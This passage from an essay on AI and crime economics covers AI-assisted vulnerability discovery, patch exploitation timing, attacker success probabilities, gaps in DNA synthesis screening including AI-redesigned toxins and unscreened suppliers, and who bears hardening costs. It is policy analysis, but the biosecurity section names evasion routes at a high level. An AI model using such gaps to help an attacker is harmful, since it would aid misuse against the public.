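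Harder targets still stop many attempts. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes testing the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on none in the top tier. If an attempt costs the same with either model, the average number of attempts per success falls from about six to between two and three. The cost of a successful attack can therefore halve even when computing gets no cheaper.

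Customers of the public service get GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on, so the 168-dollar price does not yet apply to ordinary criminals. But if open-weight models stay about half a year behind on cyber tasks, one this capable, which anyone could run without safeguards, could appear by mid-2027.

### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, which lowers v for every attacker. Geller (2026) describes such a search of internet-connected devices in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*.

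Finding a flaw before criminals do gives defenders time to release a fix, but it does not end the danger. Suppose security researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in software that runs millions of websites, and its makers release an emergency fix. Attackers can study the fix to locate the flaw, and with AI they may have a working attack before many website owners have updated, as Epoch AI's researchers did with Firefox. Owners who cannot update at once could limit access to their sites for a few days.

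A fix has to reach nearly everyone before attacks stop paying. Suppose an attacker spends 1 dollar on each website they try to break into and makes 50 dollars from each success. The attack is profitable as long as more than 2 percent of websites lack the fix. If AI cuts the cost of each try to 10 cents, the attack is profitable until only 0.2 percent lack it. Owners who update late therefore keep the attack profitable, and they are also its victims. Software makers can help by having their products update themselves, which spares owners the decision, much as a built-in immobiliser does for car owners.

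### Screening DNA orders

Some attacks need a step that no AI model can carry out alone. Someone with a computer design for a dangerous virus or toxin still has to obtain the DNA, which most laboratories order from companies that make it to specification. Many of these companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the design came from an AI model or a textbook.

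Screening has two gaps, the first of which is in the software. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins so that the DNA sequences no longer closely resembled the originals. Screening programs missed many of the new versions. After an update, the programs caught about 97 percent of those most likely to work. Here too, AI had made evasion easier, so the defence needed repair.

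The second gap is in coverage. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who agree to screen orders, have put their share of the world's commercial capacity at about 80 percent. A careful attacker can choose a supplier outside the group, so the chance of stopping one may be far below 80 percent. Even companies that screen can miss an order. In a test made public in 2024, the MIT researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 of them filled the order.

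American rules have not closed this gap. A 2024 federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover people spending their own money. In May 2025 an executive order called for a revised version within 90 days, and the government missed that deadline. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so getting the last few companies to screen would probably do more than improving the software at companies that already do.

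### Who does not respond to cost

A small obstacle is enough to stop many casual misusers, as it was for joyriders. Profit-driven offenders such as fraudsters instead calculate whether an attack is profitable, and move to another target if they can still profit from one.

A committed attacker has no profit to lose, so a higher cost does not change the decision to attack. It does limit how often the attacker can try. With a budget B and a cost of C per attempt, the chance of at least one success is

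1 − (1 − v)^(B/C)

Suppose an attacker has $10,000 and each attempt costs $2,000, enough for five attempts. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, the attacker has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If defences cut the success rate per attempt to 2 percent, that chance drops to about 10 percent. But if AI then lowers the cost of an attempt to $200, the attacker can try 50 times, and the chance rises back to 64 percent. This assumes that attempts are independent and that nobody catches the attacker between them. Each failed attempt gives the police another opportunity to catch the attacker, which is one reason defences and provider records work better together.

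State-backed actors have the largest budgets. Raising the price of a break-in from $168 to $168,000 would deter most criminals, but a government that wants access to a power grid could easily pay it. Defenders gain more against such attackers by lowering v, for example by keeping the grid's control systems off the internet, than by making each attempt more expensive.

### Who pays for hardening

Hardening costs money, and the people who can do it are often not the ones who lose when an attack succeeds. European car buyers paid for the immobiliser through the price of the car. Few would have chosen to buy one, because theft is rare and people tend to neglect rare risks. This is van Ours and Vollaard's main argument for requiring immobilisers by law.

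From October 2015, American card networks instead made shops without chip terminals bear counterfeit fraud losses that card issuers had previously borne. By 2021, shops on networks such as Visa and Mastercard were losing 7.9 dollars in every 10,000 of in-person debit card sales to fraud, issuers 4.3 and cardholders 2.5, according to the Kansas City Fed. The rule gave shops a reason to buy terminals but left issuers with less reason to get rid of the magnetic stripe, although issuers generally remain liable when a terminal reads the stripe because the chip has failed.

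UK Finance, which represents British banks, wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost of fraud. Which? reports that two thirds of the frauds in which victims are tricked into making the payment themselves now start online. A social network that carries a fraudster's advertisement could remove it before anyone sees it, but it has little financial reason to search thoroughly if the victim's bank covers the loss.

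DNA suppliers that screen orders pay for software and staff, and may lose customers to cheaper competitors that don't screen. The people protected by screening are not the suppliers' customers, so suppliers have little financial reason to do it unless a law or large buyers require it of everyone.
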